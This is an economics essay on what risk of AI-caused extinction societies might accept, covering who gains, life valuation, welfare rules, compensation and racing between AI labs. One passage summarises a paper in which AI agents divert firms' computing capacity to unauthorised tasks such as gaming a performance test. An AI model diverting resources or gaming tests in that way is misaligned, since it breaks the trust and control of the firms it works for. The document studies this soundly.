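A levy raises the cutoff much less if a country spends it only on its own citizens. Suppose the tenth of the world's people who own AI live in a country with three-tenths of the population. If that country's 20% levy goes only to its other citizens, their consumption rises to 10 while the rest of the world's stays at 1. At γ = 2, the cutoff is then 4.4%, compared with 10.4% if the same money goes to all non-owners worldwide. Sending a quarter of the revenue abroad closes most of that gap, raising the cutoff to 8.4%. As before, the figures are illustrative and start everyone at 1. The money would do even more good abroad if the other countries started out poorer.

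People in poor countries would otherwise find it hard to catch up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because importing equipment made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this faster growth stops when workers aren't needed. Natural resources wouldn't make up for it, since they bring in only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

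The amounts needed could be a small share of a very large economy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that 5% of world GDP could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year if GDP were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. Reaching that size would take roughly 40 years at Jones's 10% growth. They also imagine a country so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent standard of living. Rich donor countries already give about 0.3% of their national income in aid, so today's level of generosity would be enough in that case. But it would do little in the decades before the economy grew that large, when many of the people who had faced the risk would die.

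Bostrom and colleagues think that anyone exposed to the risk of extinction from AI has a claim to a share of its benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear as much of that risk as anyone, so they argue that fairness entitles her to some of the benefit if things go well. The principle is attractive, but no institution exists to enforce it, and a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon grow too large for others to make it share.

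### Who gets the medicine

Income from owning AI stays with the owners unless governments tax it. Drugs can spread more easily, because another dose is often cheap to make once researchers and manufacturers have developed the drug, but they can still take years to reach poor countries. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with drug combinations that cost over $10,000 a year. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a copy for about $350 in 2001, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them. By 2024 about three-quarters of all people with HIV were on treatment. Covid-19 vaccines also went to rich countries first. A year after the first vaccinations, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries.

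In both cases, poor people had to wait and many died before treatment reached them, but most HIV patients eventually got the drugs. Treatments that slow ageing might spread in the same way. But they might need constant monitoring and repeated doses, which poor health systems find much harder to provide than a daily pill.

The cutoff depends heavily on whether people wait for the medicine or never receive it. The table uses the small worked economy at γ = 2, where AI can raise growth from 2% to 10% and halve the death rate. The figures are illustrative, and the same tenth of people gain in every row. Consumption grows at 10% a year for anyone who gets faster growth and at 2% for everyone else.

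| Who gets faster growth | Who gets the medicine | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 29.0% |
| A tenth | Everyone | 26.2% |
| Everyone | A tenth at once, the rest after 20 years | 23.3% |
| Everyone | A tenth | 8.0% |
| Everyone | Nobody | 4.9% |
| A tenth | A tenth | 3.9% |
| A tenth | Nobody | 0.5% |

If everyone gets the medicine, limiting the income growth to a tenth of people lowers the cutoff only from 29.0% to 26.2%. Delaying the medicine by 20 years for the rest lowers it a bit further. The effect of the delay is small because the model also counts people born later, who get the medicine in time. Permanently excluding the rest from the medicine lowers the cutoff to 8.0%. On these numbers, a government that could guarantee people either access to the medicine or a share of the income, but not both, should choose the medicine.

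Summing life-years, as Bostrom's simplest model does, gives a very different answer. Suppose ten people have 40 years left each, or 400 years in total, and a successful launch lets one of them live another 1,400 years while the others gain nothing. The total after a successful launch is 1,760 years. Launching raises expected life-years if the chance of survival is above 400/1,760, or about 23%, so under this model a launch is worthwhile even with a 77% risk of killing everyone.

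The one winner gains 1,360 years, more than three times what all ten people stand to lose, and there is no limit on how much a single person can add to the sum. The other nine would each face a 77% chance of death and gain nothing.

Discounting changes the answer because it limits the value of a life, much as curvature above 1 limits the value of consumption. At the 3% rate Bostrom usually uses, 40 expected years have a present value of about 18 years, and an endless life has a present value of only 33. The winner can then gain at most 15 years, which is less than the 18 that one other person loses by dying, and the acceptable risk drops to 7.3%.

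## How lives are valued when incomes differ

The cutoffs so far assume the same loss from extinction regardless of who gains from AI, with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption. Jones calculated that figure by dividing what people pay for safety by the consumption of an average American. But people have unequal incomes and pay very different amounts for safety, so the size of the loss also depends on the assumption of one average consumer.

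### What people pay for safety

Most estimates of VSL come from wages. Economists compare jobs that look alike except for their rates of fatal accidents, then divide the extra pay in the more dangerous job by the extra risk of death. The premium for danger is a small part of a wage, so it is hard to separate from everything else that affects pay, such as skill and unpleasant conditions.

Other researchers ask people directly what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. Armantier and Treich (2003), in *Social Willingness to Pay, Mortality Risks and Contingent Valuation*, use such a survey from Ontario. One group would pay C$601 on average for a cut of 5 in 10,000, and another would pay C$368 for a cut of 1 in 10,000. The larger cut implies a VSL of C$1.2 million and the smaller one C$3.7 million. Standard theory predicts that people will pay about five times as much for a cut five times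 as large, but the first group offered less than twice as much as the second. A threefold error in the VSL matters here because, at γ = 2, raising the value of a year of life from 6 to 18 years of consumption would lower the average consumer's cutoff for unlimited consumption from 14.3% to 5.3%.

Richer people pay more for safety. Under Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in a person's consumption raises their VSL by γ + 1/v percent, which is 2.2% at γ = 2 and 1.2% with log utility.

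Most estimates of this gradient are below 2.2%. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed more than 60 wage studies in 2003 and found that VSL rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. Taken literally, that puts γ at about 0.4. At that value, utility has no ceiling and a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction. In 2010, Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak used data that followed workers over several years and found a rise of about 1.4%. That puts γ near 1.3, which would raise Jones's singularity cutoff from 7.1% to about 30%.

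These estimates are evidence against γ = 2, but not decisive. Surveys record income with errors, which makes VSL seem to rise more slowly with income than it does. People save part of any extra income, so VSL must rise faster with consumption than with income. Economists also infer γ from how people save and invest, and often get higher values. Still, a modeller who uses VSL to set the value of life but ignores how VSL changes with income is leaving out part of the evidence.

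### Recalibrating the ceiling

The ceiling of 7 on a year's utility is set so that a person with average consumption values a year of life at 6. In the economy where half the people consume 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the same ceiling implies that a survey of everyone would find a mean value of 7.75.

Suppose a survey of everyone finds that the mean value of a year of life is 6, in units of average consumption. With a ceiling of ū, a person who consumes c values a year at ūc² − c, in the same units. The mean of c² is 1.25 and the mean of c is 1, so 1.25ū − 1 = 6 and ū = 5.6. Someone with average consumption would then value a year at 4.6.

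The lower ceiling makes life less valuable compared with death but leaves the benefit of extra consumption unchanged. If everyone's consumption grows without limit, average utility rises from 4.27 to 5.6 instead of from 5.67 to 7, a gain of 1.33 in both cases. The cutoff is 1.33 divided by 5.6, or 23.8%, compared with 19.0% under the old ceiling and 14.3% for the average consumer.

Wage studies, however, rely heavily on workers in dangerous jobs, who tend to earn less than average. If those workers consume 0.8 of the average and value a year of life at 6 times average consumption, the ceiling has to be 10.6. The table shows how the choice changes the cutoff in the same half-poor, half-rich economy. The figures are illustrative and use γ = 2. The last two columns use Jones's growth paths, with 2% growth for anyone who doesn't gain from AI.

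| Whose choices the figure of 6 describes | Ceiling | Unlimited consumption for everyone | 10% growth for everyone | 10% growth for the richer half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with average consumption | 7 | 19.0% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| The mean of everyone | 5.6 | 23.8% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Workers who consume 0.8 of the average | 10.6 | 12.5% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

The same $10 million can therefore lead to cutoffs that differ by a factor of two, depending on who supplied the evidence. With log utility, this difference almost disappears. Moving from a person with average consumption to the mean across everyone changes ū in the formula from 6 to 5.87 and raises the cutoff for a tenfold gain from 28.2% to 28.7%.

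At γ = 2, the calibration breaks down when inequality is wider. If consumption is lognormal with a Gini coefficient of 0.4, a mean value of 6 requires a utility ceiling of only 4.0. The cutoff for a singularity whose gains everyone shares then rises from about 25% to 43%, but this cutoff is unreliable because the model also implies that about one person in fifteen is so poor that their life is worse than death. The more natural conclusion is that γ = 2, a VSL of $10 million and American inequality don't fit together in one simple utility function.

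### One figure for every citizen

With the ceiling at 5.6, a poor person in the half-poor, half-rich economy would pay 0.9 times average consumption for a year of life, and a rich person would pay 11.1 times. A government that used these amounts without adjustment would spend up to twelve times as much to protect a rich person as to protect a poor one.

*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) reports that government agencies nearly always use a single VSL for the whole population. Public resistance to varying it by wealth has blocked a higher figure for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety themselves. People also objected when the US Environmental Protection Agency used a smaller figure for older people, and the use of a lower value of life in poor countries became one of the most disputed parts of a 1990s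 report by the UN's climate panel. However, agencies often raise the figure as national income grows, so they may value the lives of people in 2050 more highly because those people will be richer, even though they don't distinguish between rich and poor people alive at the same time.

Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so multiplying the mean by the number of people gives the same total as adding up what each person would pay. Using the mean for everyone matters when someone has to pay for safety. If the government charged everyone at the mean value of 6, a poorer person would pay almost seven times what the safety was worth to them. If richer taxpayers covered the cost, the poorer person would be much better off than under a system that priced each life separately.

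A principle that values everyone's safety equally is hard to formulate. In 2008, Baker and other economists proposed weighting each person's utility so that a given cut in risk counts the same for all. Adler and colleagues show that this fails in one of two ways. If the weights stay fixed, the total of weighted utilities can change when two people swap positions, so the rule isn't impartial. If the planner recalculates the weights after each policy, the rule can score a policy as no improvement even if it makes some people richer and nobody worse off.

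They find it more plausible to assume that being alive adds the same amount to anyone's utility, whatever their income. This requires money to be as useful to a person after death as before it, which may be roughly true of someone who dies in a car crash and leaves the money to their children. It can't be true of extinction, because nobody inherits. A VSL estimated from ordinary accidents also probably understates how much people with children would lose by extinction, since those accidents leave the children alive.

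### Whose dollars count

Adding up what people would pay gives rich people more influence. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool for poor residents and tennis courts for rich ones. The tennis players may offer more money even if the pool would do more good.

To correct this, Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing how rich they would be or what risks they would face. They show that such people would multiply each person's willingness to pay by the value of an extra dollar to that person. Economists call these multipliers distributional weights. In the half-poor, half-rich economy at γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to a poorer person as to a richer one, so weighting reduces the ratio of richer to poorer people's willingness to pay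 from 12 to 1.4. Richer people's lives still count for more because richer people have higher utility. Many readers will reject even this smaller difference, but it follows from adding up utilities in this model.

Someone with a fatal disease may sensibly spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure, because the money is of little use to them if they die. This "dead-anyway" effect distorts public spending when a few people at high risk draw on money raised from everyone else. It matters less for extinction, because everyone faces the same risk, so it reduces the value of everyone's money equally.

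Armantier and Treich estimated how much unequal wealth distorts valuations based on willingness to pay. They simulated a million people with incomes and death rates like those in the Ontario survey, all paying the same amount for a safety programme. On average, people would pay C$917, but the programme raises total welfare only if it costs less than C$792 each. Willingness to pay therefore overstates the programme's value by about 15%, almost entirely because of differences in wealth. They call this modest compared with the other errors in such surveys. They also consider it an upper bound, because real taxes charge richer people more.

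The result depends on a utility function with a curvature (γ) of 0.5. At that curvature, the half-poor, half-rich economy gives the same 15%, and the error vanishes if everyone pays the same percentage of their consumption. At γ = 2, with the ceiling at 5.6, willingness to pay overstates the value of safety about threefold when everyone pays an equal amount and nearly twofold when everyone pays an equal percentage. The alternatives tested all had a curvature of 1 or less, so they offer no reassurance about the values of γ at which Jones's planner becomes cautious.

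The weights also affect whether AI is worth having. Under Jones's stopping rule, growth must exceed the annual risk of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. The table shows that value today in the half-poor, half-rich economy, with the ceiling at 5.6.

| Who gets the extra growth | Factor needed if all dollars count equally | Factor needed with distributional weights |
|---|---|---|
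| Everyone | 6 | 3.2 |
| Poorer half only | 24 | 4.3 |
| Richer half only | 8 | 12.8 |

If AI brings 10% growth at a 2% annual risk of extinction, the factor is 5. Without weights, the planner refuses AI no matter who gains. With weights, the planner accepts AI if the growth reaches everyone or only the poorer half, but refuses it if the growth reaches only the richer half. Leaving out the weights is also a choice about distribution, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

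Economists disagree about whether to weight dollars by people's incomes. Adler and colleagues trace the disagreement to two traditions: most economists in the United States add up unweighted dollars, while many in Britain and the rest of Europe start from an explicit measure of social welfare. The usual case for unweighted dollars is that taxes can handle inequality more efficiently. Armantier and Treich answer that governments lack both the information and the power to make the ideal transfers.

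### Two places to put concern for the worse off

People who agree on the weights could still disagree about AI. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, Whitmeyer (2026) compares giving each of two groups half a prize with tossing a coin to decide which group takes it all. If the groups have equal weights, the weighted total is the same either way, but a planner may care that the coin toss leaves one group with nothing. He proves that choices between outcomes that involve no risk reveal the planner's average weights but not how the planner would judge risks that fall unevenly.

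The planner therefore needs a second kind of curvature, besides the γ in each person's utility, for combining utilities across people. A prioritarian planner might, for example, add up the square roots of people's utilities. The effect depends on whether the planner takes the square roots before or after the risk is resolved.

In the economy where everyone starts at 1 and AI raises consumption tenfold, utility at γ = 2 rises from 6 to 6.9, or 15%, if everyone shares the gain. Suppose the planner takes an ex post approach, judging how people's lives actually turn out, and values each life by the square root of its utility. That square root rises by only 7%, but extinction still reduces it to zero. The gain is about half as large relative to the loss, so the cutoff falls from 13.0% to 6.7%. If a tenth of the population takes the whole gain, the cutoff falls from 1.6% to 0.8%.

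An ex ante planner takes the square root of each person's expected utility. With an extinction risk of δ and a shared gain, everyone's expected utility is (1 − δ) × 6.9, and the planner compares its square root with the square root of 6. Taking square roots doesn't change which is larger, so the cutoff stays at 13.0%. With a concentrated gain, the cutoff falls only from 1.62% to 1.57%, even if people know in advance which group they are in.

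This ambiguity affects Bostrom's claim that giving extra weight to the worse off favours launching AI sooner. In the half-poor, half-rich economy with the ceiling at 5.6, a planner who adds up utilities would accept a 23.8% risk for a shared singularity. Applying the square root ex ante raises that to 24.3%, because poorer people gain more, but applying it ex post lowers it to 13.0%, because the planner then counts the people who die as the worst off of all, however rich they were.

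John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 explains why neither approach has won general acceptance. If each person and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner never overrules a unanimous preference, then the planner must add up people's utilities, perhaps with weights. An ex post prioritarian planner has to overrule people. At a 10% risk with shared gains, for example, everyone would accept the gamble but the planner would refuse it. Defenders of the ex post approach can reply that good prospects do not compensate someone who has died. The ex ante planner respects people's prospects but ignores inequality that chance creates later. If nobody knew who would end up owning the AI, this planner would treat a future with a few rich owners as perfectly equal.

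Another weakness of the ex post result is that it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility, including the utility of death, changes no individual's choices and leaves the cutoff at 13.0% when the planner adds up utilities. But it raises the ex post square-root cutoff from 6.7% to 9.1%. The choice of function affects the result even more. If the planner used logarithms instead of square roots and kept death at zero, no gain would justify even the smallest risk of extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

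### Whether a shared disaster is fairer

The economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi in 1967 with a case about fairness. Suppose a planner can give an indivisible benefit to one of two people. If we add up utilities, giving it to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. An ex ante prioritarian agrees, but faces a problem once the coin lands, because tossing again would seem fairer than accepting the result.

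Extinction passes Diamond's test, since it gives everyone the same chance of dying. It also leaves no survivors who are better off than the victims. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, responds to Diamond's criticism and defends judging risks by their final outcomes. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, develops a rule that avoids some of the problems with both this approach and the ex ante approach. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equal level of utility for everyone that would be as good as the actual distribution, then averages these levels across outcomes. When a risk creates no inequality, the rule gives the same answer as an ex ante approach.

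Under Fleurbaey's rule with the square-root function, the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 19% chance of extinction, whereas for Jones's planner it is as bad as a 10% chance. Fleurbaey's rule gives the certain deaths more weight because they create inequality between the nine-tenths who live and the tenth who die.

Many people feel the opposite, that losing everyone is worse than losing the same expected number of people separately. Jones notes that this instinct could lead to more cautious cutoffs. A planner can express it by taking the square root of everyone's total utility, so that each further death does more damage than the last. That planner would consider a 5.1% risk of extinction as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. The table compares the rules on the tenfold gain, again as illustrative arithmetic at γ = 2.

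| How the planner judges | Cutoff, gain shared | Cutoff, a tenth take the gain | Extinction risk as bad as the certain death of a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up utilities | 13.0% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Square root of each outcome (ex post) | 6.7% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Square root of each person's prospects (ex ante) | 13.0% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 13.0% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Square root of total utility | 6.7% | 0.8% | 5.1% |

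Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that, when people's risks are independent, a planner who wants to equalise them can't also be averse to catastrophes. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both die. Extinction is the extreme case of this conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe, because everyone faces the same risk and would die together.

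There is little evidence about what the public wants. Adler and colleagues report that several government agencies build an aversion to catastrophes into their decisions, but that surveys do not find public support for a higher VSL in disasters that kill many people. Those surveys dealt with accidents that leave society intact, so they are weak evidence of how people would value preventing a disaster that left nobody to rebuild.

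Fleurbaey's rule also raises the question of whether the planner should count people who died long ago. If they are included, extinction no longer affects everyone alike, because a child would lose most of her life while her great-grandparents had already lived theirs. It would also be odd if a decision about AI depended on how well people lived in ancient Rome. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines how to keep the welfare of the dead out of such decisions while staying within Fleurbaey's family of rules. To do this, the planner must either add up utilities or use a special multiplicative formula, which allows a concern for inequality only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

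## Whose judgement sets the acceptable risk

The planner who adds up everyone's welfare exists only as an aid to calculation. In practice, voters, investors and a handful of companies decide how fast AI develops, and each weighs different gains against the same risk of extinction. A model with a single consumer can't show conflict between them because it includes only one set of preferences.

The two-group economy shows how far apart the opinions can be. AI raises the owners, a tenth of the population, from a consumption of 1 to 91, while the workers stay at 1. At γ = 2 an owner's utility rises from 6 to 6.99, so an owner who thinks only of themselves accepts an extinction risk of up to 14.2%. The planner accepts 1.6%. Workers gain nothing and accept no risk, and since they outnumber owners nine to one, a majority vote rejects AI at any risk above zero. (These figures, and the others worked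 out below for this economy, are illustrative.)

The vote protects the workers only because they are the larger group. If AI raised nine-tenths of people to 11 and left a tenth at 1, the majority would accept a 13.2% risk for everyone, including a minority that wanted none, while the planner would stop at 12.0%. Voting doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain or lose.

If the gains reached everyone, voters could also accept more risk than the average consumer, because the median person consumes less than the average. If consumption is lognormal with a Gini coefficient of 0.4, the median person consumes 0.76 of the average and would accept an 18.8% risk of extinction for unlimited consumption. The average consumer would accept 14.3%, and the planner about 25%. Whether democracy makes AI policy more cautious therefore depends mostly on whether the typical voter expects a share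 of the gains.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists have a standard test for approving a policy that hurts some people. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is efficient if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if no compensation is paid. Much of the cost-benefit analysis that governments use is based on this test.

If AI carries a 10% risk of extinction in the two-group economy, a worker needs a utility of 6.67 after AI to be no worse off in expectation, because nine-tenths of 6.67 is their current 6. That means consuming 3 instead of 1. Compensating nine workers at 2 each takes 18 of an owner's gain of 90, or a fifth. The owner still consumes 73, and a 90% chance of that gives an expected utility of 6.29, more than their current 6, so AI passes the test. But if the owners keep the whole gain, average expected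 utility falls from 6 to 5.49, and the planner rejects AI.

AI passes the compensation test until the risk of extinction reaches 13.0%, when the winners would have to pay the losers so much that everyone consumes ten times what they started with. The cutoff is the same for one average consumer who receives the whole tenfold gain, because when everyone starts out equal, the average consumer would accept a risk exactly when the winners could compensate the losers. The one-consumer model therefore assumes that the winners make these payments, which may never happen.

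The table shows what happens when a government collects part of the owners' gains and shares it among the workers.

| Who decides | No levy | 5% levy on owners' gains | 20% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner, for themselves | 14.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Hypothetical compensation test | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| The planner | 1.6% | 6.2% | 10.4% |
| A majority of voters | none | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The levy hardly changes the owners' view, and it never changes the result of the test, which depends only on the total. It greatly changes the views of the planner and the voters, who nearly agree once the levy reaches 20%.

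When people start with different incomes, some risks that the planner would accept can fail the test. In the half-poor, half-rich economy, someone consuming one and a half times the average would refuse a risk above 9.5% however much they received, so AI with a higher risk fails. The planner would accept a 19.0% risk for a singularity whose gains everyone shared, because the poorer half's gains outweigh the richer half's losses.

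### Does it matter that nobody pays?

Kaldor argued that economists can judge whether a policy enlarges the total, and politicians can decide who gets it. Hicks later added that if a country adopts every policy that enlarges the total, the winners of one will often be the losers of another, and over time nearly everyone should come out ahead. Governments also routinely impose small risks of death without compensating the people who bear them. A new motorway kills some people who never use it, but people living nearby aren't paid for the risk. If every such risk required individual payment, very little would get built.

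Amartya Sen objects that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody has lost and we can approve the change without any test. If they don't, it's hard to see why a worker should be reassured that an owner could have compensated them.

Hicks's answer also relies on a long series of policies, which extinction would end. Even if the gamble succeeds, workers whose labour no longer has a market are unlikely to recover their losses from the next policy. The comparison with motorways is also poor at these levels of risk, because the compensation a worker requires rises so steeply. In the two-group economy, a worker would accept a 0.1% risk for 0.6% more consumption and a 1% risk for 6.5% more. For a 10% risk, consumption would have to triple, and above 14.3% no increase would be enough.

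Another problem with taking the value of life from wages is that the workers could have turned the dangerous jobs down. Using their wages to justify a risk that people can't refuse, and for which they receive nothing, treats a price that some people accepted as if everyone had agreed to it.

Some philosophers, in the spirit of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, would compare one person's complaint with another's instead of using totals. At a 10% risk with no payments, a worker loses 0.60 in expected utility and an owner gains 0.29, so the worker's complaint is stronger. The two complaints balance at a risk of 7.6%. This is more permissive than the planner's 1.6% because the comparison ignores the fact that there are nine workers for every owner. It is also based on people's prospects ex ante, so someone who prefers to judge outcomes would object to the calculation.

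### Why payment can't come afterwards

After an ordinary fatal accident, a court can make the company pay the victim's family, but extinction would leave no court, company or family. The workers would get their extra 2 only if AI turned out to do no harm, so it would be a premium for bearing the risk and could never compensate for the loss.

For the same reason, the threat of damages is a weak deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build powerful AI, finds that private liability makes unsafe deployment more costly. This seems right for disasters after which courts still function, but a developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster that kills everyone.

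Paying people in advance hardly helps either. At the worked economy's 2% discount rate, a worker's future is worth 300 units of utility, so a 10% risk of extinction lowers their expected utility by 30 units. A year of unlimited consumption beforehand would add at most 1 unit, which would compensate for a risk of about a third of 1%.

The remaining option is for the owners to promise payment, and workers have to believe them. At a 10% risk, workers need an expected utility of 6.67 if AI goes well. They get 6 if the owners break the promise and at most 7 if they keep it, so no promise is large enough unless workers think they have at least a two-in-three chance of being paid.

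There are reasons to doubt AI companies' current promises. OpenAI has suggested a national wealth fund and a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and Anthropic has raised the idea of sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay on how voters may react to AI, compares such plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. It argues that lasting social contracts usually come from pressure by the people affected, as the New Deal did. If so, a worker's best security is the ability to refuse, as the household in Chen's model did.

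### Developers who expect a rival to go ahead

A private developer's judgement should resemble the owner's, since the developer counts their own death but nobody else's. The founders of AI companies are best placed to start the gamble, but they should be the least willing to take it because they already consume more than the average person. On Jones's calibration at γ = 2, someone who consumes 100 times the average would accept at most a 0.14% risk of extinction in return for unlimited wealth.

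Some developers may think the risk is tiny. Others may want something consumption doesn't measure, such as a much longer life, and in Jones's model even rich people would take large risks for that. Competition is another explanation, and it applies even to a developer who thinks the gamble is a bad one.

Suppose two companies could each launch an AI that carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and the winner's owners would see their consumption rise from 1 to 91. The owners would accept a risk of at most 14.2% for that gain, so neither company would launch if the other didn't. Now suppose one of them is certain to launch. If the other stays out, its owners have an 80% chance of keeping a utility of 6, for an expected utility of 4.8. If it joins, they have an even chance of winning if everyone survives, which raises their expected utility to 5.2. So it joins, and it would do so even if having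 a second competitor raised the total risk to 26%. The owners of both companies end up worse off in expectation than if neither had launched.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

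In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves the industry towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the market is above a critical size, and in less crowded markets it can make development safer. A firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions, since a common rule would spare them a race that none of them wants.

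Racing becomes bad for the racers at the critical size, but the public would have reason to object much earlier. In the two-group economy, an AI with a 5% risk of extinction is worth the risk for an owner but not for the workers or the planner.

### The most reckless competitor

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that greater danger can make developers more careful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the danger is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is that both race. When it is high, racing can't last and the firms hold back. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint works because each firm can see what its rival is doing and respond, so it is harder to sustain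 if companies can hide their most capable systems for a while.

"Low" here means low relative to the profits at stake. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only because it ends those profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. A risk low enough that both firms race could still be far higher than the planner would accept.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. In that model, coming second doesn't protect a company from the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make waiting more attractive. The disagreement depends on whether a company that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

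In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete for a prize through an activity that threatens all their lives if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even when they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. For AI, this would mean that caution by most developers does little to lower the shared risk.

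It isn't clear that fewer competitors would help. In Polborn's model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and extra players make everyone less reckless, but in his 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make the race riskier. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even slow deployment, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

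Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the labs' speed comes from rivalry and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. In his calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Rivalry accounts for about 65% of that difference, or 44% if racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe rather than 75%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other inputs to fit it, so the split between the two causes is more informative than the levels of speed and risk.

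The labs would choose the 69-month pace if they decided together and considered only their own interests. Counting everyone else's deaths would favour a slower pace, while counting customers' losses from waiting would favour a faster one. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model the race continues as before.

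### Investors who take the danger as given

Two rival AI companies might manage to hold back together, but they need investors, who are more numerous than developers and less able to restrain one another. Suppose a million investors could each buy a stake that takes them from 1 to 91 and adds one millionth of a 20% extinction risk. Each investor gains by buying, whatever the others do, because staying out barely changes the risk. If they all buy, their expected utility falls from 6 to 5.6.

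*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* studies a milder version of the problem. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to unauthorised tasks such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that everyone loses part of their output.

Markets provide some restraint on this diversion. When agents divert more computing to the unauthorised task, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. The agents also value profit, so some of them return to useful work. But a greater danger of the shared loss weakens this restraint, because it lowers expected profits but not the reward from the unauthorised task.

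Each investor takes wages and the probability of the loss as given. But if they all add capacity, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes the loss more likely, which directly reduces people's income and leads to still more diversion. In the paper's numerical example, at the level investors choose, another unit of capacity costs 0.200 in welfare terms but returns only 0.141 to society. Welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity.

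Share prices wouldn't necessarily fall as the common loss became more likely. With log utility, the value of a claim on future output wouldn't change. The loss cuts what the claim pays, but it also makes people poorer, so each dollar they still receive is worth more to them, and the two effects cancel. At γ = 2, for example, a loss that halves output doubles the value of the claim's payout to its holders, so greater danger would raise the claim's price. Extinction risk can't raise the price this way, because no shareholders would be alive to use the dividends.

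The case for less investment is weaker when the economy has more than one sector. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. In 25 of the paper's 27 combinations of parameters, a small expansion of one of two sectors raises welfare. But a small charge on AI capacity in both sectors raises welfare in all 27, so these results still favor broad restraint on investment.

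Everyone in the model supplies labour and owns the firms, and the loss is only partial. Investors therefore build too much only because they ignore their joint effect on wages and risk. If the investors were a small group whose gains cost workers their wages, they'd have another reason to invest more than the planner would like.

### What polls can tell us about income and risk

Polls are the nearest thing to a vote on AI, and they show a worried public. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites poll figures collected by an AI agent. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday.

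Yet few people treat AI as urgent. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that AI isn't among the twenty issues that matter most to Americans, and that at most 1% named it the most important issue in a Fox News poll in spring 2026. People who think AI might destroy humanity "someday" may have in mind a distant date or a small chance, so we can't derive a risk cutoff from their answers.

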